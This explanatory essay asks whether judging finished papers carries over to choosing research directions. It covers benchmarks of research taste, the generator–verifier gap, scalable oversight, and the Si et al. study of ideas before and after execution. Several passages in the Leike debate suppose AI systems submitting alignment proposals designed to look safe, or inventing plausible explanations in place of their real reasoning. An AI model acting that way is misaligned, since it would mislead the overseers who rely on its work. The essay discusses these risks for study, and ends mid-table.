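# Whether skill at judging finished papers transfers to choosing research directions

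## How does judging a finished paper differ from choosing what to research?

Before a study begins, someone decides whether its question deserves the time and money. This is a prospective judgment, made before any results exist. After the study ends, other researchers read the paper and advise a journal or conference on whether to publish it. This process, called peer review, relies on retrospective judgment, which is made once the results are in.

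Language models, the systems behind chatbots, now both judge finished papers and choose what to research. Developers have built "AI scientist" systems that propose ideas, run experiments and write papers with little human help, and these systems use models to decide which ideas and papers go forward. A model that reviews papers well might still choose ideas badly. Existing tests seldom show whether it does, because most tests of research judgment are retrospective, as Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) point out in *TasteVal*.

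Researchers often use "research taste" for the wider ability to pick worthwhile problems and experiments and draw the right conclusions from the results. The machine-learning researcher Chris Olah, in *Research Taste Exercises* (2021), uses it more narrowly, to mean roughly the ability to choose good problems, while Jaffe and Sherburn also count designing and interpreting experiments. On the wider definition, a reviewer already exercises part of research taste, because much of reviewing is checking whether the results support the conclusions. The two skills should therefore overlap somewhat, but it is doubtful whether the overlap extends to choosing problems and experiments before there are any results.

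### The same study at three stages

Suppose a research group wonders whether a small language model learns addition better when its practice problems go from easy to hard. The group has a research direction, meaning a problem it could pursue next, but no plan yet.

A month later, the group has a proposal, which is a written plan with a hypothesis and a way to test it. The group will train two copies of the same model on a million addition problems, one in random order and the other sorted by number of digits. It will then test both copies on 2,000 new problems. The group will repeat everything five times from different random starting points, which will take 60 hours on one graphics processor.

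The paper is finished after three more months. The sorted copy scores 81% on average and the random copy scores 74%, and the gap appears in all five repeats.

| Stage | What a judge can see | What the judge must guess |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bare question | The question, plus whatever the judge knows of earlier work | Whether anyone has answered it already, what experiment would settle it, the cost, the answer, and whether the answer would matter |
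| Proposal | The hypothesis, the comparison, the test and the budget | Whether the effect exists, whether it is larger than the variation between repeats, whether the group can make the plan work, and who would use the result |
| Finished paper | The scores, the variation between repeats and the authors' interpretation | Whether the code is correct, whether the gain holds for larger models, and whether anyone will build on it |

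Some judgments don't require results. The copy trained on sorted problems sees the longest ones last, so it may win on a test of mostly long problems just because it practised them most recently. A careful reader can spot this in the proposal as easily as in the paper. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests only this kind of judgment: whether a planned experiment can test its hypothesis, regardless of whether the idea is new or will turn out to be true.

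Other judgments depend on the results. The same proposal could have led to a paper in which the two copies score 74.5% and 74%, and reviewers would probably have liked that paper less. Whoever read the proposal had to give one verdict for both possible papers. A favourable verdict may still have been right even if the gap turned out to be half a point.

### Peer review of the finished paper

The group might send its paper to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the largest machine-learning conferences. Most datasets on research judgment come from ICLR because it is one of the few venues that publish the whole review process, including reviews of rejected papers, as *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2025) explains. A dataset of only accepted papers would contain no examples of failure.

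Authors submit to ICLR anonymously. Three to five anonymous reviewers write comments, score the paper separately for soundness, presentation and contribution, give an overall rating, and state how confident they are. In 2024 and 2025 the overall rating could be 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 or 10. The authors then respond in writing (the "rebuttal"), reviewers may change their scores, and an area chair, who oversees the paper's review, weighs their recommendations. ICLR tells reviewers to decide what problem the paper tackles, whether the approach is well motivated, whether the evidence supports the claims, and how significant the work is. A paper does not have to beat the best existing results.

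ICLR (2026) counted 19,525 valid submissions and 76,139 reviews for its 2026 conference. It accepted 5,355 papers, which was 27.4% of the submissions but 39% of the papers that reached a decision, because authors withdrew about 5,000.

Review scores are noisy, and reviewers of the same paper routinely disagree. Kargaran and colleagues found that in 2025 reviewers raised 23% of their scores after the rebuttal. These changes pushed nearly 20% of the papers that had been in the top 30% out of it, so it matters when a researcher collects the scores. ICLR reset its 2026 scores to their pre-rebuttal state after a leak exposed the identities of authors and reviewers. A dataset that pools 2026 with earlier years therefore mixes pre-rebuttal scores with revised ones.

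### What someone choosing a direction faces

Every paper at ICLR presents an idea that its authors thought was worth months of work and results they thought were worth writing up. A researcher deciding what to do next chooses from a much less filtered set of ideas. Olah estimates that someone who puts effort into brainstorming will have tens or hundreds of ideas for each one they try. Many of those ideas are half-formed, and someone whose experience comes from judging papers has seen few of the ones that researchers dropped.

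Reviewers and research groups also apply different standards. A reviewer can recommend the addition paper because it is sound and teaches the field something, without considering what else the group could have done with those months, but the group has to consider the alternatives. Let *p* be the chance that a direction works out, *v* its value if it does, and *c* the effort it takes, measured in the same units as *v*. If failures are worth nothing, the group wants the direction with the largest *p* × *v* − *c*. Suppose the addition study has an even chance of yielding something worth 10 and takes 2 units of effort, for a total of 3. A riskier project with a one-in-ten chance of yielding something worth 100, and which takes 4 units of effort, comes to 6. The riskier project is the better choice even though it will probably fail. By the time a reviewer sees a paper, the group has already spent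 *c*, and most of the uncertainty about whether the direction would work out is gone.

Estimating *v* is itself hard. In *rTaste* (2026), a test of how well AI agents judge early-stage research, reviewers estimate who would act or think differently if the experiment's question were clearly answered, with options from "nobody" to "several topics". They also estimate how many of ten researchers would have put the idea on their own list of follow-ups. The second estimate also matters when choosing what to research, because an idea on nearly everyone's list will probably get done anyway.

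Reviewers also get feedback faster than researchers choosing what to study. For its 2027 conference, ICLR scheduled reviews to be released on 5 November 2026 and final decisions on 16 December, so reviewers can compare their scores with their colleagues' within weeks, though they learn only whether they agree. Testing an idea often takes months, and Olah concludes that researchers get only a few pieces of feedback on their taste each year.

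People choosing research directions usually get no feedback on the ideas they turn down. ICLR keeps rejected papers online and their authors can submit them elsewhere, so anyone can check years later whether a rejection was a mistake. But a rejected direction usually leaves no record. If the group had dropped the addition study, it would not have learned of the seven-point gain unless somebody else happened to run the same experiment.

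### Three meanings of transfer

People who say that skill at reviewing transfers to choosing could mean any of three things.

Transfer could mean that the same judge does well with and without the results. One way to test this is to give a judge finished papers and proposals made by removing the results from comparable papers, then compare its accuracy on the two. If the judge does well on the papers but no better than chance on the proposals, its skill depended on seeing the results.

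Transfer could mean that training on finished papers improves judgment of proposals. To test this, researchers would train a model further on reviews or citation records and check whether it ranks untested proposals better than it did before. A model could improve and still be a poor judge of proposals, or it could be good at both tasks without having learned anything about proposals from papers.

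People who say the skill transfers could also mean that using the judge to pick ideas leads to better research. Testing this requires carrying out the judge's picks and others chosen at random or by a different judge, then comparing the results. Even an accurate judge adds little if the ideas in the pool are all about equally good, and nothing if nobody can get the best ones to work. A mediocre judge can still help when ideas are easy to generate but take a lot of time or money to test, because a small edge then prevents many wasted experiments.

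### How to score a judge

Many experiments show a judge two items and ask which is better. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the better item, so 32 right out of 50 is 64%, and guessing would average 50%. When there are few pairs, luck can shift the score considerably. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) compares models with human experts on 92 pairs of AI safety proposals, and each model's score has a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points either way.

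A model's answer can also depend on which option comes first. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) therefore presents each pair in both orders and counts a match only if the model picks the same option both times, which lowers the score expected from random guessing to 25%.

In other experiments, judges answer yes or no on each item. The false-positive rate is the share of bad items that the judge passes as good. If a judge passes 8 of 10 strong proposals and 27 of 90 weak ones, the false-positive rate is 27 out of 90, or 30%. Plain accuracy is a poor measure when most proposals are weak, since a judge who rejected all 100 would be right 90% of the time. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on strong and weak items. The first judge's rates are 80% and 70%, which average to 75%. The judge who rejects everything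 gets 0% and 100%, which average to 50%, the same as guessing.

The share of strong work among a judge's picks depends on the pool as well as the judge. In the example above, the judge passes 35 proposals, of which only 8, or 23%, are strong. If the same judge reviewed 100 papers, half of them strong, with the same success rates, it would pass 40 strong papers and 15 weak ones, so 73% of its picks would be strong. A judge that works well on conference submissions can therefore pass mostly weak ideas from an unscreened pool.

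Ho and colleagues gave 12 models the same proposals twice, once with a neutral prompt and once with instructions to reject unless the proposal was clearly strong. The average false-positive rate fell from 74.0% to 19.9%, but the share of strong proposals that the models recognised also fell, from 91.8% to 36.2%. Balanced accuracy works out at about 59% before and 58% after, so the models became stricter but no better at telling the proposals apart.

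### Substitutes for research quality

All of these measures require a decision about which items really are good. Nobody can observe research quality directly, so experimenters use a substitute.

ICLR provides plenty of reviewer scores, but the reviewers saw the results. *SoundnessBench* labels a proposal strong if reviewers rated the full paper highly for soundness, so a good plan can get a bad label because the authors ran the experiment badly. To check for this, Ho and colleagues had 12 machine-learning researchers judge 327 of the 1,099 proposals from the hypothesis and plan alone.

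Citations are evidence that other researchers noticed a paper, so an idea that nobody pursued has none. They also take years to accumulate. Drawing on earlier research into how science works, Trehan and Chopra argue that citations reflect the authors' visibility, the venue's prestige and network effects more than quality.

Benchmark results, the scores an idea gets on a fixed test after someone has run it, come closest to an objective answer. But they also depend on how well someone codes the idea and runs the experiments, so a good idea scores badly if its code has a bug. They also exist only for problems that already have a scoring method. Jaffe and Sherburn designed their tasks to be easy to verify with quick feedback, and they give the model the problem to solve. In open-ended research, as Trehan and Chopra stress, someone has to pick the direction before any such measure is available.

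Expert preference avoids these difficulties because experts can compare proposals before there are any results, but experts often disagree. Baig and colleagues estimate that their researchers initially agreed with one another 53% of the time, barely above chance. Agreement rose to 68% after the researchers discussed their differences in pairs, counting only preferences they held with strong confidence. Keeping only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale raised it to 77%. This filtering makes the labels more reliable, but it also removes the close calls. The study also never ran the proposed research, so the experts could agree and still be wrong.

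Some experimenters look instead at what researchers chose to do. Trehan and Chopra use the next steps that authors recommend in their own papers, and *IdeaTaste* (2026) uses the papers that a research community later releases. Both present the human choice as a point of comparison rather than the correct answer. A proposal that matches no later paper may be a bad idea or a good one that nobody pursued.

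## Is research easier to evaluate than to produce?

A research group that can recognise good ideas doesn't have to be good at producing them. It could ask a language model for a thousand and keep the best few. This makes sense only if recognising a good idea is easier than producing one. This difference in difficulty is called the generator–verifier gap, and several prominent AI researchers think it is large in research.

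In 2022, Jan Leike, who then worked at OpenAI on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), wrote that he found it much easier to tell whether an alignment idea was promising than to come up with a good one. *A minimal viable product for alignment* proposed building an AI system just capable and trustworthy enough to speed up alignment research, then using it to help align stronger systems. Leike wondered what the best of 100 ideas from a future model would look like, or the best of a million.

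Picking the best of a million untested ideas requires predicting how they would turn out. But most of the evidence that evaluating is easier than producing comes from tasks where the checker can examine a finished product.

### Problems whose answers are quick to check

The idea comes partly from computer science. Suppose a puzzle has 50 switches and 200 rules. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and at least one of the three must be in its named position. Anyone can check a proposed setting by going through the 200 rules. Finding a setting that satisfies them all looks harder, because there are 2⁵⁰ possible settings, about a million billion. There are cleverer methods than trying each one, though. Computer scientists call this kind of puzzle 3-SAT.

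A setting that works is a certificate, meaning extra information that lets someone quickly confirm that the answer to a question is yes. A yes-or-no problem is in the class NP if there is a fast checking procedure *V* such that the answer to a question *x* is yes exactly when some certificate *w*, not much longer than *x*, makes *V*(*x*, *w*) accept. "Fast" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of *x*. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve that fast without a certificate. Nobody has proved whether P and NP are the same. Most computer scientists believe they differ, in which case some answers are much harder to find than to check.

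This definition covers only "yes" answers. Someone can show that the puzzle has a solution by presenting one, but to show that it has none, they have to rule out every setting, and no known kind of short certificate works for all unsolvable puzzles. "This plan has no serious flaw" and "no other project would be a better use of the year" are also claims about every possibility.

The gap in difficulty between producing something and checking it varies widely by task. The AI researcher Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, points out that a team of engineers needs years to write the code behind a site like Instagram, while any user can quickly see whether the site works. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Checking can also be harder than producing. Anyone can propose a diet of only bison and broccoli in a few seconds,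 but finding out whether it is good for people would take years. Wei thinks many scientific hypotheses are also easier to propose than to test.

### The case for a gap in research

In a 2023 talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike argued that evaluation is easier than generation in many fields. For example, spectators can tell who is winning a match without being able to play well, and shoppers can choose a smartphone without being able to build one. He granted that there are exceptions in cryptography, where encrypting a message is much easier than breaking the encryption, but claimed the principle holds for academic research, including alignment research. He had already listed this principle among five reasons for optimism in a December 2022 essay, which Longterm Wiki's *Jan Leike Argues for Alignment Optimism* reproduces in part.

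John Wentworth, who disagrees with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, guesses in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) that Christiano thinks checking solutions is generally "easy", and not just easier than finding them.

Many examples from ordinary research and development suggest that work is easier to evaluate than to produce. Physicists can confirm that general relativity explains existing observations far more easily than they could have invented it. Engineers can test a new graphics processor without knowing how to design one. A mediocre theorist can often recognise an important new concept that they would never have thought of. In machine learning, the gap is smaller if the checker has only the paper, because a proper check often requires the code or an independent replication. In all these cases, though, someone has already found the theory, built the processor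 or run the experiment.

Leike also expects AI systems to make evaluation easier. People are bad at finding bugs in a large program, but if a second model points to a line and gives an input that makes the program fail, a person can confirm the bug fairly easily. In his talk he imagined people training an assistant on tasks they can evaluate alone, using it to evaluate harder tasks, training a better assistant on those, and so on. He thought that with just one assistant, people could get alignment research free of any flaw they could confirm once someone pointed it out. He acknowledged that the difficulty is knowing when to trust the assistant.

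Leike also argues, without relying on examples, that if people can't recognise a good alignment proposal, human researchers have the same problem as AI systems, because they can't convince anyone to adopt their own good proposals. A commenter on his 2022 post answered that people could still rely on a researcher's record on other problems. Another added that human researchers may make honest mistakes but probably don't design proposals to look safe when they aren't. Readers of human research rely partly on the author's good faith, and they may not be able to rely on a model's.

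### Objections and replies

Wentworth argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022) that people think checking is easier than generating because they draw on a biased sample. NP contains only problems whose answers are quick to check, so examples from NP can't show that checking is usually quick. As a counterexample, he points out that it is trivial to write a program that eventually stops, such as one that prints a single word and ends, but no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it stops.

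A commenter compared writing and checking a program that stops to making and measuring a pile of sand more than six inches tall. You can make a twelve-inch pile and be sure it is tall enough, but if someone hands you a pile that is 6.0000001 inches tall, you need very precise instruments to judge it. In practice, you would ask for a taller pile. Someone who wants a program that stops can likewise reject any program they can't understand.

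A research group could pursue only ideas that are obviously good, but other groups will probably see the merits of those ideas too and may already be working on them. A good judge is most useful for ideas whose value is unclear, so a group that rejected all of them would gain little from having one.

Other commenters objected that Wentworth's program comes without a proof, which can make a large difference to how hard it is to check. For example, someone can multiply the primes 89 and 97 to get 8,633. If the primes were hundreds of digits long, a person who saw only the result would have great difficulty confirming that it was the product of two primes, because they would have to find the factors. But whoever made the number can supply the factors as a certificate, and then checking is quick. So a task that looks harder to check than to do may become easy to check if the person who does it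 also supplies a certificate.

Someone defending Wentworth replied that people find reviewing papers easier than writing them only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every problem. If missing a problem meant a death sentence, they argued, almost nobody would feel competent to review. The other side answered that almost nobody would feel competent to write papers either, and that delegating work to AI requires only a meaningful chance of catching bad work.

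In software security, confirming that a program has no holes is very hard, but confirming a particular hole is usually easy once someone points it out. One commenter had looked at results from the underhanded C competition, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once shown where to look. Another commenter asked how this helps, since fixing one reported problem after another never shows that none are left. Both points seem right. An assistant that finds flaws can help a group reject bad proposals, but the group still has to choose among those in which the assistant found none.

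The commenters on Leike's post also worried about selecting heavily for a reviewer's approval. By Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. One commenter imagined 2²⁰⁰ written proposals that look promising to a human reviewer, of which 2¹⁰⁰ are correct. A system that picked at random from the promising ones would have almost no chance (2⁻¹⁰⁰) of finding a correct one. A follow-up comment guessed that 2¹⁵⁰ proposals might look promising even after an expert had thought about them for five years, which would still leave 2⁵⁰ promising proposals for every correct one.

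These numbers are invented, and the count also applies to proposals by people, who sometimes write good ones. People don't pick at random from everything that would persuade a reviewer. The response was that people know how they arrived at an idea and can trust the process as well as the output. An AI system may think so differently that it would find it easier to invent an explanation people can follow than to actually reason that way.

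Leike replied that people are unlikely to be able to tell all the good alignment proposals from the bad ones, or even to avoid ever accepting a bad one. He was more optimistic about the weaker claim that people with AI assistance are better at evaluating proposals than at generating them. He added that missing good proposals matters much less than accepting bad ones, because a model can always generate more.

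Suppose one idea in 100 is good and a model generates 1,000. A judge who recognises only a tenth of the good ideas but never passes a bad one will find one good idea. A judge who recognises every good idea but has a false-positive rate of 5% will pass ten good ideas and about 50 bad ones. For nine in ten of the second judge's picks to be good, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. So even if judging ideas is easier than producing them, it may not be easy enough for a group to rely on a model's picks.

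Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, is more pessimistic and doubts that people could verify an AI system's contributions to alignment at all. One commenter on Leike's post describes Yudkowsky as confident that any system smart enough to help with alignment would also be trying to kill people, and finds this view poorly explained. But choosing research can go wrong even if AI systems aren't working against people, and Joe Carlsmith begins *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) with the evaluation problems that could arise in that case.

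Much of the remaining disagreement is about which fields have a large gap between the difficulty of producing research and the difficulty of evaluating it. One of Leike's commenters thought the gap was huge in mathematics, physics and computer science, much smaller in fields that rest on complicated judgments, and somewhere in between for alignment. Carlsmith thinks much of alignment research resembles biology, physics and computer science, where people have a decent record of evaluating work, or at least a better one than in philosophy or futurism. Researchers in those sciences can run experiments, though they still have to notice when one measurement captures what they care about better than another.

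The stage of the research matters as well as the field. A physicist checking a result can look at the data, while a physicist deciding what to study next has to predict what the data will show and who will care, which is closer to futurism. Evaluating well also depends largely on knowing what to ask. A manager who can't program can see that an app runs, but may not think to ask whether another programmer could modify it later. Choosing a direction is mostly a matter of working out which questions matter, so evaluating a direction well may be little easier than coming up with it.

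### What a checker can inspect

A certificate for research would come with the work and let a checker confirm its value with less effort than redoing it. Proofs come with a certificate that they are correct, experimental papers come with part of one, and research directions come with none.

A reader can check each step of a mathematical proof without knowing how the author thought of it, though the checking may take anything from minutes to months. Readers can also miss errors. Mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map until one of them found the error eleven years later. If the author writes the proof in a formal language, a computer can check every step, often in seconds or minutes. People then only have to make sure that the formal statement means what the author intended, though neither kind of check shows whether the theorem was worth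 proving.

In the addition study, which is an experimental paper, the models gave 20,000 answers over the five repeats. If the group shares these answers, anyone can use them to recompute the average scores in seconds, but not to check that the group trained the models as the paper describes. That would require training the models again, which takes 60 hours on a graphics processor. This is still much less work than the original study, because the checker doesn't have to think of the experiment or spend months getting it to work. Finding out whether the gain holds for larger models would take a new and probably more expensive study.

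A judge who sees only the proposal can still check several things. An hour or two of searching may turn up an earlier paper that answers the question. Careful reading may reveal that practising the longest problems last gives an unfair advantage. The judge can also work out whether five repeats are enough. Suppose each copy's score typically varies by 3 points from one repeat to the next. The difference between two averages of five scores has a standard error, or typical error due to chance, of 3 × √(2/5), or about 1.9 points. A true gap of seven points would probably be detectable, but a gap of two would be hard to distinguish from chance.

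None of these checks shows whether the true gap is seven points, two or zero. The group could run a single repeat in 12 hours, but the standard error would then be 3 × √2, or about 4.2 points, so even a seven-point gap might be luck. A pilot like this is often still worth running because it gives the judge some results to look at, so the judgment is no longer purely a prediction.

A direction on its own is even harder to check. If the addition study fails, another way of ordering the problems might still work, so one failure doesn't show that the direction was bad. A success wouldn't show that it was the best use of the group's time either, because to confirm that a direction was the best of 20, the group would have to pursue all 20 long enough to give each a fair chance. Nobody chooses directions this way, so whoever evaluates one has to predict how it would turn out.

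Before the results are in, the evidence that can be checked mostly gives reasons to reject an idea. An earlier paper can prove that the idea isn't new, and a reader can point to a flaw in the plan, but nobody can offer similar proof that an idea is new or that a plan has no flaws. Reviewers of finished papers get a lot of practice at finding such problems, so this part of their skill should carry over to screening proposals. It won't help them much in judging which of two sound proposals will lead to something important.

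In his essay, Wei proposes a "verifier's law": the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He lists five conditions that make a task easy to train on. The table applies them to a formal proof, the addition paper and the choice of a direction.

| Wei's condition | Formal proof | Addition paper | Choice of direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone agrees what a good answer is | Yes, once they agree on the statement | They agree on the scores, but perhaps not on what the scores mean | Experts often disagree |
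| A check takes seconds | Often | Seconds to recompute the scores, 60 hours to retrain the models | Months or years |
| Many checks can run at once | Yes | Yes, with enough processors | Only as many as the group can afford to pursue |
| The check closely tracks quality | Yes, for correctness | Fairly closely, apart from variation between repeats | Loosely, since a good direction can fail through bad luck or bad execution |
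| The check can rank answers | No, a proof is valid or it isn't | Yes, by the size of the gap | Only through a substitute such as citations |

Wei notes that people can make some tasks easier to verify by doing work in advance. A teacher with an answer key can mark a competition problem at a glance, and a programmer with a good set of tests can check code without reading it. The nearest equivalent for research directions is a set of past decisions whose outcomes are now known. But building such a set requires waiting for those outcomes, and it will mostly contain directions that people pursued.

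Leike, who now works at Anthropic, suggests a way around the problem in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). He accepts that research taste is hard to evaluate reliably and may therefore be hard to automate. But models could try many things, including ones that a researcher with better taste would skip, and people could then filter the findings and have models replicate the most interesting ones several times. People would judge results afterwards instead of ideas in advance, but the experiments would have to be run first. Many groups could afford the 1,200 processor hours needed for twenty studies like the addition study, but almost no one could afford twenty attempts to train a very large model.

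Leike adds that decisions based on taste take up only a small fraction of his team's research time. The time spent may understate their importance, since a choice made in an afternoon can commit a team to months of work.

### Measurements in language models

The gap is easiest to measure in tasks where researchers know which answers are right. In his 2023 talk, Leike described an experiment in which he and his OpenAI colleagues had people look for flaws in summaries, with or without critiques written by a language model. A model wrote some of the summaries, people wrote others, and a third group contained subtle flaws that people had added deliberately. Readers found more flaws in all three kinds when they had the critiques. The effect was modest, and Leike acknowledged that the deliberate flaws may not have been very hard to find. The experiment did not involve research, and readers could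 confirm a flaw by comparing the summary with the original text.

Leike also proposed a more general test, which he credited to his colleague William Saunders. Researchers take a model's answer to a real question and plant a subtle error in it. They show each evaluator either the original or the altered version, chosen at random, and give some evaluators help from an AI assistant. If the assistant is useful, the evaluators who have it should find more errors. An audience member objected that evaluators might learn to spot signs of editing rather than the error itself, and Leike agreed that this could be hard to prevent.

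Researchers could run this test on proposals by planting a flaw in the design, such as an unfair comparison. Using it to study the choice of directions seems harder, because they would have to change a worthwhile question into a worthless one, and they would already need good judgment about directions to be sure they had done so.

More recent work often uses a measure called performance gap recovered, or PGR. Suppose a model trained on labels from a weak judge could end up anywhere between the weak judge's own accuracy and the accuracy it would reach with correct labels. PGR is the share of that distance it covers:

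PGR = (accuracy achieved − weak judge's accuracy) ÷ (accuracy with correct labels − weak judge's accuracy)

If the weak judge gets 60% right, a model trained on correct labels gets 80%, and a model trained on the weak judge's labels gets 75%, then the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 15 ÷ 20, or 75%. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike says PGR has made progress measurable in several areas of alignment research, including scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI on tasks that are hard for people to evaluate. But calculating PGR requires correct labels, which research directions don't have.

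Leike reports much less success on what he calls hard fuzzy tasks, which include alignment research itself. His team spent a good part of 2025 trying to improve supervision on these tasks and made little progress. They don't know why, but their best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which they have labels don't benefit from reasoning. If so, giving a judge more time to think won't help much, and being able to examine an answer at length is less of an advantage than it is in mathematics.

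Some evidence suggests that models may be better at producing research ideas than at judging them. Leike says that Anthropic's Claude models have passed his team's brainstorming interview for researchers since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025. In *rTaste*, agents proposed good experiments but ranked them poorly, and models in *TASTE* had trouble choosing between safety proposals. The models that Ho and colleagues tested approved most weak proposals unless told to be strict.

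These results don't prove that the gap is reversed, because the tasks weren't equally hard. A model asked to propose a good experiment can choose a topic it knows well and stick to ideas that are clearly good enough. A model asked to judge ideas has to assess whichever ones it is given, including some that are nearly equal in quality. Still, a group that uses a model to filter ideas is giving it this harder task.

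The judge may also share the generator's blind spots. A commenter on Leike's 2026 essay argued that human science corrects its errors because different groups make different mistakes and criticise one another, whereas one model, or several closely related ones, may keep making the same mistake. If a model proposes an idea because it overrates some method, a copy of that model will probably overrate the idea too. A proof checker can catch a mistake in a proof even if every model misses it, but a research group may not find out that a direction was a mistake until it has done the work.

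## Do human judgments made before the results match those made after?

The most direct way to test a judgment of an idea is to carry out the idea and have experts judge the finished work. This is expensive, and earlier studies had tried it with only one or two AI-generated ideas each. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) did it with 43 ideas, some from people and some from a language model. Experts' scores for the ideas poorly predicted the scores for the finished projects.

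### Scoring the ideas

The ideas came from an earlier experiment. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) paid 49 researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle language, to write one proposal each. All the proposals were for new ways of prompting language models, so that testing them later wouldn't take much computing power. Of the 49 writers, 37 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average the writers placed their idea in the top 43% of those they had worked on. So the ideas were fairly ordinary, and the writers didn't have to spend months on them.

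An AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated 4,000 rough ideas on each of seven topics, discarded duplicates and ranked the rest. The researchers used its 49 top-ranked ideas. One researcher also picked 49 ideas from the agent's output by hand, 17 of which were among the agent's top 49. All the proposals followed the same template, and a language model rewrote them in the same style to hide which ones people had written.

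79 researchers wrote 298 reviews, scoring the proposals from 1 to 10 on several criteria. They rated the agent's top-ranked ideas as more novel than the human ones (5.64 against 4.84) but about equally good overall. The overall scores correlated strongly with excitement (0.85) and novelty (0.73) but barely with feasibility (0.10), so reviewers apparently gave little weight to whether anyone could make the idea work.

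The reviewers also disagreed a lot. To measure this, Si and colleagues repeatedly split each idea's reviewers into two halves, used one half's scores to find the top and bottom quarters of the ideas, and checked whether the other half agreed. The two halves agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% by chance and 71.9% for papers about language models at ICLR 2024. Reviewers of the ideas probably agreed less because they had no results to judge, but that may not be the only reason. The proposals were all similar in kind and scope, while conference submissions range from excellent to badly flawed, which makes the best and worst easier to tell apart.

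The agent's ranking method had similar trouble. Given pairs of ICLR submissions rewritten as proposals, it picked the accepted one 71.4% of the time but matched the experts' ratings of the new ideas only 53.3% of the time.

### Carrying them out

For the 2025 study, 43 researchers each carried out one idea. People had written 19 of these ideas and the agent had produced 24. Each researcher chose a topic but received a random idea within it, so nobody could pick the idea that looked best. They had three months and spent an average of 103 hours writing code, running experiments and writing a four-page paper. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. Another 58 experts then wrote 181 reviews of the projects without knowing where the ideas came from.

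The table shows the average scores before and after, and the correlation between the two sets of scores.

| Criterion | Human ideas, before and after | AI ideas, before and after | Correlation for human ideas | Correlation for AI ideas |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novelty | 4.91, 4.90 | 5.78, 4.73 | −0.08 | −0.02 |
| Excitement | 4.40, 4.48 | 5.65, 3.90 | 0.21 | −0.32 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83, 4.78 | 6.00, 4.13 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
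| Overall | 4.60, 3.97 | 5.38, 3.41 | 0.16 | −0.09 |

Before the experiments, reviewers preferred the AI ideas on all four criteria. Afterwards the human ideas scored higher on all four, although with so few projects these final differences could be due to chance. There is much stronger evidence that scores fell further for the AI ideas than for the human ones. A group choosing between the two sources by their early scores would have picked the AI ideas and got no better results.

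The human ideas kept nearly the same average score on three criteria, but the correlations between scores given before and after the results are close to zero. The ideas that reviewers liked beforehand were mostly not the ones they liked afterwards, so the stable averages aren't evidence that reviewers had judged individual ideas well.

With only 19 or 24 ideas, these correlations have a margin of error of more than 0.4 either way, so the true relationship could be moderately positive. Disagreement among reviewers also pulls the correlation towards zero. Suppose the scores of two separate panels would have a correlation of 0.2 when they judge the same ideas and 0.6 when they judge the same finished projects. Even if the best ideas always became the best projects, the expected correlation between the scores before and after would be only about 0.35, the square root of the product of those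 two numbers. The study therefore can't show that an idea's quality is unrelated to how the project turns out. But a group that chooses ideas from a handful of reviews has to work with the same noisy scores.

Noise less easily explains why the AI ideas' scores fell further than the human ideas' scores, though chance in which ideas were drawn may have contributed. The AI ideas that researchers carried out had scored 6.00 for expected effectiveness, compared with an average of about 5.5 for all the agent's ideas. The human ideas that were carried out had scored 4.83, compared with 5.10 for all the human ideas. Unusually high scores tend to fall on a second measurement and unusually low ones tend to rise, but this could account for at most about 0.8 of the 1.8-point difference between the two falls.

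### Why the scores changed

Reviewers of the ideas often assumed that the method would work. One wrote that an idea would make "a solid paper worthy of acceptance at any conference" if the experiments succeeded, but added that this was hard to predict. Reviewers of the finished projects could see whether the experiments had succeeded, and nearly all took this into account. One gave a low overall score to a method for making models more empathetic because it did little better than a basic prompt asking for empathy.

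The later reviewers also raised problems that did not depend on the results, such as weak comparisons, unusual measures of success and heavy computing requirements. A careful reader could have found some of these in the proposals. The earlier reviewers may have missed such flaws because they did not look for them, in which case a better review form might help. Some flaws may also have been introduced after the first review, because the researchers who carried out the ideas changed about three details per project.

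A few of those changes made the projects less appealing. Reviewers had been excited that one AI proposal would have native speakers judge a model's answers. The researcher who carried it out used a language model as the judge instead, and a later reviewer complained that nobody had checked the answers by hand. Researchers made this kind of substitution, usually to save time and money, in six AI projects and no human ones. Leaving those six out did not change the study's conclusions.

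The results of carrying out an idea also depend on the skill of whoever does it, as *IdeaScientist* (2026) warns. In economics, *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) attributes 29% of the quality difference between AI-generated and human papers to execution and the rest to the ideas. In the study by Si and colleagues, reviewers gave the code for human and AI ideas the same average score, 3.58 out of 5, and thought both sets of projects had followed the original plans about equally well. Worse execution is therefore unlikely to explain why the AI ideas' scores fell further. Differences in skill could still weaken the correlations, since only one person tried each idea.

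### How consistent reviewers are when they have the results

The scores given to finished projects are also opinions, and other reviewers might have scored them differently. NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference similar to ICLR, tested this in 2014 and 2021 by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, revisited the first experiment, which they had run as the conference's chairs. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) reported the second in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*.

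| | 2014 | 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Papers that two committees reviewed | 166 | 882 |
| Papers that only one committee accepted | 25.9% | 23.0% |
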